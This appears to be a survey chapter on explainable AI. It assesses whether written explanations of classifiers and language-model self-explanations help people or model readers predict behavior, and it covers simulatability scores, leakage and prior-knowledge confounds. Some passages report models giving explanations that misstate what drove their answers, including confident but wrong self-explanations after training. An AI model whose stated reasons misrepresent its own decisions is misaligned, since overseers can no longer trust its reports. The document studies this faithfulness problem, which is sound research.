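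Text explanations made little difference in another study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, adapted Hase and Bansal's two-round design to the language model GPT-4. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a related question. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers produced the related question.

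Participants' comments help explain this variation. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They did badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, or when a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. The study had no group that saw feature weights, so it can't show whether text works better than numbers.

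In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested conversational explanations, which are closer to what the practitioners interviewed in 2022 had asked for. Forty-two people used a deliberately weak model to predict bicycle rentals. All saw plots of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could also ask a chat assistant about the model, while the others had a page of written questions and answers.

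Both groups learned something about the model. They correctly answered 48% of questions about how it worked, compared with 20% for guessing, and their own rental predictions were more accurate than the model's. But the chat and written-page groups did not differ in performance, and people made only modest use of either format. Everyone saw the plots, so the study cannot show how much the text added. Kruschel and colleagues present these results as preliminary and plan a larger study.

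### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Menon and colleagues also asked 25 people with at least some university education to rate the three kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. For overall preference, MaNtLE averaged 3.44, Anchors 3.28 and LIME 2.16. The difference between MaNtLE and LIME was statistically significant (p < 0.001). People praised MaNtLE's plain wording, but some found it "not descriptive enough" and wanted the detail that LIME gives about each feature.

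These ratings are good evidence that people without technical training would rather read a sentence than a list of weights, but they are not further evidence that the sentence helps them predict the classifier. Anchors was nearly as popular as MaNtLE, yet its readers became less accurate on both tests.

Hase and Bansal checked whether people predicted a classifier more accurately when they rated its explanations highly. The students in their study rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had made its prediction. On tabular data, LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings, at 5.36 and 5.10, but accuracy rose by 11 points with LIME and hardly at all with Composite. In the counterfactual test on tabular data, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for text was similar. A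 small link between ratings and accuracy is still possible, but a high rating did not reliably show that an explanation had helped.

Later studies found similar gaps. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance*, people did not perform best with the explanations they preferred. In the heatmap experiment, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative for the explanations most likely to mislead. Hong and Roth found that after people read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two points. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy when language models replaced human readers.

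## General-purpose language models that describe another classifier

People preferred MaNtLE's sentences to lists of weights, but Menon and colleagues had to train a model specifically to write those sentences. Recent systems avoid this training by prompting general-purpose language models, such as GPT-4o, to write the explanations. These systems differ mainly in the evidence they give the language model.

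| Arrangement | What the text rests on | Where an unsupported claim can enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads inputs and predictions and states a pattern | The predictions in its prompt | Several patterns may fit, and the model may choose the one it expects from general knowledge |
| The model puts the output of a tool such as LIME or SHAP into words | The tool's weights or rules | The tool may misrepresent the classifier, and the model may add reasons or drop details |
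| The model acts as an agent that runs explanation tools and answers questions | Whatever the chosen tools return | The model may pick an unsuitable tool, misread its output or answer without running one |

Suppose LIME gives long hours a weight of 0.2 for one graduate in the income example. A language model might write that the classifier favors people who work long hours because they are more productive. That sentence extends one person's weight to everyone and adds a reason that isn't in LIME's output.

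### Stating a pattern and testing it

GIFT (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024), a system for image classifiers, works most like MaNtLE. It starts with pairs of images, each made up of an original and a slightly altered version that the classifier labels differently. One model describes each change in words, for example that a red object became purple. A language model then reads all the descriptions, along with the labels before and after each change, and proposes patterns that hold for the whole classifier.

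A single change usually has several explanations. If a red metal ball turns brown and the label changes, the classifier could be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown ones. Reading many changes together narrows the choice, but the descriptions may be wrong and the language model may still invent a pattern. GIFT therefore drops candidates that are only weakly related to the labels and tests the rest by editing images. An editing program adds the feature to images that lack it and removes it from those that have it. The score, called the causal concept effect, amounts to

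$$\mathrm{CaCE}=\frac{1}{|X|}\,\Bigl|\sum_{x\in X}\bigl[M(x_{\text{with}})-M(x_{\text{without}})\bigr]\Bigr|$$

where $X$ is the set of test images and $M$ is 1 if the classifier gives the label in question and 0 if it does not.

The same test works for tables. In the earlier example where degrees and office jobs coincide, the degree scores 0 and the job scores 1. In the main income example, education scores 0.5, because changing it alters the prediction for five of the ten people. However, the formula adds up the effects before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. If long hours helped graduates and hurt an equal number of other people, hours would score 0 even though the classifier uses them.

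For a classifier that detects red metal objects, the complete rule scored 62% and no other candidate scored above 43%. GIFT also found the right rule for classifiers that detect cyan, purple, metal or rubber objects in simple synthetic scenes. But the correct rule scored 71% for purple objects and only 24% for metal ones, so a low score does not prove a rule wrong. A correct rule can score low if, for example, the editor removes one metal object from a scene with several, because the correct label stays the same.

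GIFT is not model-agnostic, because it uses the classifier's internals to create the altered images. *DEXTER* (2025), which writes reports on image classifiers as a whole, also needs internal access. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier's probability for the chosen label guides the next description. This can take up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per label on two high-end graphics processors. The result is a list of five words for each label.

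The main test measured how close these words were in meaning to the label's real name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for one classifier and 0.49 for another, compared with 0.03 for random words. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that this score can penalize a faithful description. One classifier gave the label "space bar" to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible, so "typing" describes its behavior well but is further in meaning from the label's name.

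The test of UNBOX on bird photographs is more informative. UNBOX linked land birds to "branch" and water birds to "water", which are known shortcuts in that dataset. The researchers then used these words to find images that break the pattern, and retrained a classifier with those images. Accuracy on the group classified least accurately was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training.

Some text classifiers return only a label, with no probabilities and no documentation of what the label means. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each label of such a classifier with a set of representative sentences. The classifier gave variations on these sentences the intended label about 92% of the time. This figure resembles a precision score, but the reader still has to work out what the sentences have in common.

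### MAINLE: a decision tree in plain words

MAINLE explains one prediction at a time by putting the output of an existing explainer into words. Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025), in *MAINLE*, divide the work among four agents:

- The Parser collects the input's feature values and its label, and asks the user for anything missing.
- The Explainer runs LORE, a tool that fits a decision tree to the classifier's behavior near the input. LORE also returns the rule behind the label and some changes that would lead to a different label.
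- The Translator turns this material into a detailed text.
- The Simplifier shortens the text, removes technical terms and answers the user's questions.

Every component except the Explainer is a language model. The system works with any classifier of tabular data, and Serafim and colleagues tested it with three kinds of classifier on five datasets.

Simplifying an explanation can remove details a reader needs to apply it. For an iris flower that the classifier labeled "virginica", one detailed text gave cutoffs of 6.96 cm for sepal length and 2.26 cm for petal length. The simplified text described both only as high, which does not help a reader predict another flower's label.

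Follow-up questions give the language model more opportunities for error. In a sample conversation, a user asks what would happen if the flower's sepal width were low, and the Simplifier's answer is that the label would probably change to versicolor or setosa. Setosa is unlikely, because this flower's petals are 6.3 cm long and every setosa in the iris data has petals shorter than 2 cm. Running the classifier on the altered flower would have shown the actual label, but the Simplifier works only from the tree and its rules. It has no information about what kind of model the tree imitates, and in another conversation it treated the original classifier as a decision tree.

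Twenty-five people rated the detailed and simplified texts from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Detailed text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| Free of technical jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Simple | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Complete | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Concise | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The abstract reports an improvement on all criteria, but the rating for completeness fell. Both texts came from MAINLE, so the study does not show whether people would prefer MAINLE to LIME, Anchors or a plain decision tree. Participants also did not have to predict the classifier's output.

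Four language models also judged the texts, with inconsistent results. GPT-4o gave the simplified texts higher scores for completeness but chose the detailed text as more complete in 22 of 25 direct comparisons. Gemini 2.0 scored the detailed texts higher but chose the simplified one in 20 comparisons.

Serafim and colleagues warn that the explanation will be wrong if LORE's tree misrepresents the classifier. They say this did not happen in their experiments, but they report no figures for how often the tree or the text agreed with the classifier. They leave for future work the question of how simplification affects fidelity.

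### GloVE: from LIME's words to rules for a whole classifier

LIME's output can also be a starting point for a group explanation. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains language models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Its system, GloVE, produces rules for the whole classifier and has the most extensive agreement tests of the recent group-level systems described here.

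The method first explains single predictions. In one example, a classifier wrongly labeled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A separate language model proposes concepts that could support each label, such as distressing imagery for "harmful" and a culinary context for "harmless". LIME finds the words that influenced the classifier, here "cut off" for "harmful" and "fish" and "cooking" for "harmless". Another language model then discards any concept that these words do not support. The resulting explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context.

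Gajcin and colleagues say these concepts have been verified as sufficient to change the classifier's decision, but the procedure checks only whether a concept fits the words. For example, "cut off" could fit both "distressing imagery" and "violent language", and the check cannot determine which of them, if either, affects the decision.

GloVE then groups similar concepts from many explanations. A language model suggests names for each group, and a program called FactReasoner picks the one that follows from the most concepts in that group. Repeating this produces a short list of rules. A mathematical guarantee limits how much the names can differ from the original concepts, but it weakens with each round. If FactReasoner requires a probability of 0.9, the guarantee falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its original strength after ten rounds.

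The team compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from individual words, on seven datasets of prompts. For the classifier Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules gave the same label as the classifier 85% of the time on average, compared with 52% for GELPE. For LlamaGuard, GELPE's rules matched slightly more often, 80% to 78%, but on three datasets they missed most of the prompts that LlamaGuard labeled harmful. GloVE had the higher F1 score, which combines precision with the share of those harmful prompts found, at 0.81 compared with 0.60.

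Some of the high scores may be easy to get. With FactReasoner removed, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 5% of one dataset and 0% of another, with F1 scores of zero. This would happen if the rules called nearly everything harmless while Granite Guardian called nearly everything harmful. Always guessing "harmful" would then match Granite Guardian about 95% of the time on the first dataset and nearly always on the second, compared with GloVE's 88% and 95% in the main test.

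Eighteen people also used the rules to predict how a classifier would label ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had no group that made predictions without an explanation. People rated GloVE as more useful (p = 0.04), but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand its rules.

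### An agent that tests its claims

TalkToModel, the dialogue system by Slack and colleagues, translates a user's question into one of a fixed set of operations and returns the result. This leaves little room for invented reasons, but it limits what the system can answer. Newer agents let a language model choose the tools and write the reply. FAX, the method introduced in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), has the agent test its draft before the user sees it.

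The agent plans which tools to use, runs them and writes a draft. It then splits the draft into claims and looks for those that rely only on SHAP, on a summary of past behavior or on the language model's own knowledge. For each of these doubtful claims, it can run up to three tests on the model it is explaining. A test either edits the input and records the new output, or searches for an edit that changes the output. If the draft claims that a feature caused a decision, but removing that feature doesn't change the decision, the agent deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, the agent omits the claim or states it as uncertain.

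FAX explains one case at a time, and a claim that passes its test may be false for other cases. In the income example, the claim that a degree led to "high" is true for a graduate who works 40 hours, because the prediction becomes "low" without the degree. Someone with a master's degree who works 60 hours would get "high" even without the degree, so the same claim is false for them.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX mainly on three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. Each program picks an action for every state of the game, so it resembles a classifier whose labels are actions. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. One of the 41 test questions is why a program made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

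To score an answer, an evaluating language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs a change to the game state with the action the program should then take. The researchers run the program on the changed states, and the score is the share of correct predictions. They also ran a similar test on three tabular datasets, where the predictions are about whether a change raises or lowers a label's probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

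| Method | Game | Tables | Tables, classifier retrained without its top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TalkToModel | not tested | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agent that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| FAX without testing its claims | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the game, testing claims scored more than twice as high as the best alternative. Without the tests, the agent's answers scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.17 for faithfulness, so fluency was not a guide to faithfulness. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without running tests did not help, giving a faithfulness score of 0.18. When Kim and colleagues compared both approaches on the same drafts, testing did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

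The size of the gain is less certain. FAX scored 0.40 when the researchers repeated the evaluation and 0.28 with a smaller evaluating model, though it stayed ahead both times. The evaluator bases its tests on each answer, so an answer that makes simple claims may get easier tests. FAX also has an advantage because the score depends on predicting the results of edits, and its answers can report the results of edits it has already tried. In the tabular test, predictions that copied an edit from the explanation counted for only 0.3, but Kim and colleagues describe no such discount for the game. They did not compare FAX with an agent that made as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims.

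Testing claims also increases token use. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same agent without the tests. The evaluation included no human participants, so it does not show whether FAX's answers help readers.

### What the language model already knows

On the original tabular classifiers, the language model without tools scored highest, even though it could not query the classifier. The datasets were German Credit, COMPAS and a set of diabetes records, all widely used in research. A language model can guess that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes, and this is probably true of a classifier trained on real patients. The explanation may therefore predict the classifier's outputs well without using any evidence about that classifier.

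Kim and colleagues checked this by removing each classifier's most important feature (glucose, prior crimes or loan amount) and retraining it. FAX's score hardly changed, but the score of the language model without tools fell from 0.74 to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or to 0.68 according to its text. The language model's score fell sharply on COMPAS but rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on the diabetes data. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, so they treat the result as a warning sign rather than a measurement of how much the model relied on prior knowledge.

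Menon and colleagues replaced the feature names in MaNtLE's training tables with random strings. A general-purpose model given the same task, however, may have read about the Adult census data many times. Given ten rows from it, the model could write that education leads to a high income without using the classifier's predictions.

The papers on MAINLE, GloVE, UNBOX and FAX do not compare their systems with MaNtLE, and no recent system appears to have been evaluated on MaNtLE's own test. A general-purpose model could be tested without any training by giving it the same kind of ten-row sets from the same 12 classifiers and having it write one sentence about each set. Running the test with the real column names and again with neutral ones, then scoring the sentences on new rows, would show how much the names contributed to the model's score.

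## Using a language model as the reader who tests an explanation

Tests with people are slow, and most of those described so far were small. A language model can replace the human readers and make thousands of predictions. It can also read explanations in any wording, unlike the parser that scored MaNtLE's templated sentences.

### The procedure and its score

The procedure follows Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, with a language model in place of the student. The language model receives an input and the classifier's label for it, then predicts the label for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The score is again the simulatability gain, which is the language model's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them.

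A reader that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, one test used the explanations that Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, gave for its own predictions. Other models predicted its answers with 65.73% accuracy before reading the explanations and 69.51% after. The gain was 3.78 percentage points out of a possible 34.27, so the readers made 11.03% fewer mistakes with the explanations.

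Normalizing makes results with different starting points easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise. If readers start at 90%, an error of one point in the second score changes the normalized gain by ten points. Losses can also count for more than the largest possible gain. A rise from 90% to 100% scores 100%, the maximum, while a fall from 90% to 75% scores −150%.

### Models that explain their own predictions

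Mayne and colleagues studied self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answer. They turned rows from seven tabular datasets into short written descriptions. Five datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover and bank marketing, the sixth was the Adult census dataset, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. Eighteen language models released in 2025 answered a two-choice question about each case and explained their answers.

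Five other models acted as readers. In the datasets of personal or medical records, each new case was a real row that differed from the explained one in at most two features. Using real rows avoids impossible combinations, such as a child listed as retired, which careless perturbations can produce. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases. The table shows results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the readers.

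| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 11.03% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.18% | 81.44% | 10.27 | 35.61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 36.51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 9.55 | 34.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 28.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 8.06 | 28.38% |

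Self-explanations helped readers predict the behavior of all 18 models, but the benefit varied widely by subject. The average normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions clearly worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 continued straight, killing four men, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal.

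For the ten models with published figures, the share of cases that all five readers got wrong after reading the explanation ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading, but the readers might have got some of the cases wrong without the explanation too.

Part of the gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, readers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to 12% to 20%. Any text that made readers more likely to predict an unchanged answer would have some of this effect, even if it named the wrong features.

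Qwen 3 0.6B is an extreme case, because it nearly always chose the same answer within a dataset. A reader who repeated its first answer would usually have been right, yet the five readers reached only 69.51% accuracy even with explanations. A group explanation such as "this model almost always answers yes" would probably have helped them more than any explanation of a single prediction.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another classifier

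LIME, Anchors and MaNtLE explain a separate program, while a model explaining itself may have access to information that no outside method has. To measure any such advantage, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different model family.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, outsider's explanation |
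|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from other models still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on such knowledge.

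This result is only partly encouraging for tools that explain other classifiers. The outside models were justifying their own answers, which happened to match. Language models trained on similar text may give similar weight to chest pain or education, whereas a random forest may rely on a quirk of its training data that no language model would predict. The same testing procedure can be used on such classifiers, but the size of the gain may differ.

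*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) is closer to MaNtLE's task of finding a rule in labeled rows. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty artificial tasks with two numerical features, such as separating two spirals or the squares of a checkerboard. For each task, the model saw 160 labeled points and, without tools, had to label 40 more, describe its rule in words, and write the rule as a formula that a program could run. They used a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, only in a separate comparison with the predictions of standard classifiers.

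Claude's stated rule did not match the pattern in the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of these, its predictions still largely fitted the pattern, so the rule poorly described how it had labeled the points. In the other ten, the predictions did not fit the pattern either.

The figure of 14 is therefore not a count of unfaithful explanations, because a wrong rule can be faithful if the model's predictions are wrong in the same way. Garnelo and Czarnecki could have tested faithfulness by running each formula on the 40 points and comparing its labels with Claude's, but they used the formulas only to draw the boundaries the rules implied. The study does show that a fluent rule from a strong language model can be wrong even with only two features and 160 examples.

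### Feature weights put into words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' self-explanations with the output of MExGen, a feature-attribution tool. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. MExGen altered parts of each passage to find the sentences and words that most influenced the answer, much as LIME does for a classifier. A fixed template then turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences.

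The reader, GPT-5-mini, had to predict how the same model would answer another question about the passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
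| Most influential word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| The tool's output, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own reason, given after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and the template sentence did better than a reason given after the answer. Rewording the tool's output more fluently removed most of its benefit. This matters for systems such as MAINLE, which use language models to make technical explanations easier to read.

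It is less clear that these explanations helped the reader understand the model. In the paper's general description, the reader receives the passage, but the prompts in its appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. The reader therefore has to predict the answer to a factual question about a text it cannot see, and a sentence quoted in the explanation may simply supply the missing fact.

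In one published example, rewording removes such a fact. The first question is who patented an engine in 1805. The quoted sentence answers it but also mentions a related invention from 1804. The reworded version keeps the patent but omits the earlier invention. This omission doesn't affect the explanation, but it would matter if the next question were about 1804.

Two further checks partly support this interpretation. When the reader predicted Llama, a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised accuracy by 4.5 points, although Llama could not have relied on most such sentences. The sentence the tool chose as influential raised it by 16.9 points, so the tool's choice did matter. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the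 benefit comes from information about the task rather than about the particular model.

But missing text cannot explain all the results in the table, because adding the most influential word to the sentence removed no information and still cut Llama's gain from 16.9 to 8.9. The gains also depend heavily on the reader. With DeepSeek-R1, the template sentence raised accuracy by only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still raised it by 17.9.

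### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also contain the label the reader has to predict. For example, the explanation of a classifier's label for a film review might read "the review is negative because the acting was terrible". The reader can predict the label from the word "negative" alone, so the prediction would be correct even if the classifier had ignored the acting.

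Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, introduced a score that controls for this. It first checks whether a reader can predict the label from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the explanation leaks the label. The score is the average of the gains for leaking and non-leaking explanations, with both groups counting equally:

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

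Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the label and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The adjustment keeps the many leaking explanations from hiding that the others lower accuracy.

Asking about a new input makes this kind of copying less useful, because the reader already has the first input's label and needs the new input's label. But an explanation can still reveal what the labels mean. Researchers sometimes replace label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" so that readers cannot rely on general knowledge. In the income example, an explanation that Class 1 means "people who earn more" would let the reader guess incomes from general knowledge again.

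*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested for this problem on text classifiers. It compared several concept-based explanation methods with a baseline that only named the class behind each anonymous label. The baseline contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than all the concept-based methods. The paper recommends including such a baseline whenever a test hides the label names.

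### Readers that can do without the explanation

A reader that can see the label names may solve the classification task and ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined this using language models of up to 15 billion parameters as readers, with LIME, written reasons and concept-based explanations. Half of the classifier's predictions in the test were correct, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%.

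On several datasets, readers scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the label names, without seeing any explanations or classifier predictions. Even a reader who matches all of the classifier's correct predictions must also match at least 40% of its errors to reach 70%. Readers and classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, so balancing the test was not enough to remove the benefit of prior knowledge.

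Explanations added only small gains for three of the four readers, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. Explicitly telling a reader to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. In one test that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one explanation gave "teeth" as a sign that a person is a dentist and another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against it, yet both led to the same average accuracy of 71.2%. The clearest gains came on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where readers needed more help. Larger models that reason before answering may make better use of explanations.

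Subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it removes prior knowledge from the score, but does not ensure that the reader uses the explanation. A gain near zero can mean that the explanation was useless or that the reader did not use it.

Well-known datasets make the problem worse because a language model may have memorized them. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the training examples and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label those rows. A program learning only from the examples could never give the missing label, but Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on the iris and breast cancer datasets. A reader with this knowledge could predict the outputs of any accurate iris classifier without learning anything about the classifier.

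One remedy is to choose cases where the reader's prior knowledge leads to the wrong answer. In one part of *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this by keeping only new questions on which the reader and the model being explained disagreed about the correct answer.

### The choice of new inputs

A faithful explanation of one case may be little help with a very different case. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as they let the new case differ in up to one, three and then five features. Results from tests that allow different numbers of features to change are therefore not directly comparable. A test of a group explanation would also need cases from across the group, not only close neighbors of one case.

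Other studies with different tasks found no benefit. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark, tested four explanation methods on two language models. Averaged over all topics, readers did no better with any of them than with no explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five readers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered inputs. The Qwen models' ordinary self-explanations did not help, and the paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain why Mayne and colleagues did find a benefit. Their finding therefore holds for short questions about tabular records, but not for explanations in general.

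### Model readers compared with people

Even among language models, how much explanations help depends on the reader. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of about 34% and 23%, though Gemini answered a smaller set of questions. The ranking of models by how much their explanations helped varied much less across the five readers, with a rank agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

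Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations, described earlier, compared model readers with people more directly. Explanations raised a weaker model reader's accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by only 2. On the questions people answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if both guessed at random.

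These gains are not fully comparable. People saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the averages for the model readers also include explanations from two other models. People also had to guess every time, while the model readers could apparently decline, since the paper reports how often they guessed. If they declined more often without an explanation, some of their gain may come from answering more questions. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a model reader's gain as an estimate of a person's.

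The only comparison of this kind to include both LIME and Anchors used trained programs instead of language models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained a program on examples of inputs, explanations and correct answers, then tested it on new examples. It compared the program's accuracy with people's on three tasks: predicting a classifier's output, predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and detecting whether the training data contained a particular error. The human results for the first task come from Hase and Bansal, and the other two tasks had 20 people for each explanation.

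| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Predict the effect of a change | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Detect a data error | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |
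| Detect a data error | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Detect a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The program and the people did best with the same explanation on each task, but their accuracy differed by up to 33 points. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the program to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. They also warn against interpreting small differences.

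The agreement on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks. The program saw the explanation of the case it had to predict, so LIME's weights could reveal the label, whereas the students in Hase and Bansal's study had to predict new cases without explanations. The study also did not establish that LIME helped people more than Anchors.

### Training models to give more useful explanations

If a reader can score an explanation automatically, developers can also use the score to train the explainer. Hase and Potts rewarded language models for step-by-step reasoning that let a reader predict the models' answers to altered questions. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it and was trained on the versions that passed.

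In one setting, the original question included a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored one answer. The reader had to judge from the model's reasoning whether the cue had changed the model's answer. Training raised the score on this task by about 35 points, on a measure that weights detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms equally. For ordinary related questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer.

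More worryingly, *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations from models trained in another way helped weaker readers but made stronger readers less accurate. Training had made the explanations confident and specific about what would change the model's answer, but they were often wrong.
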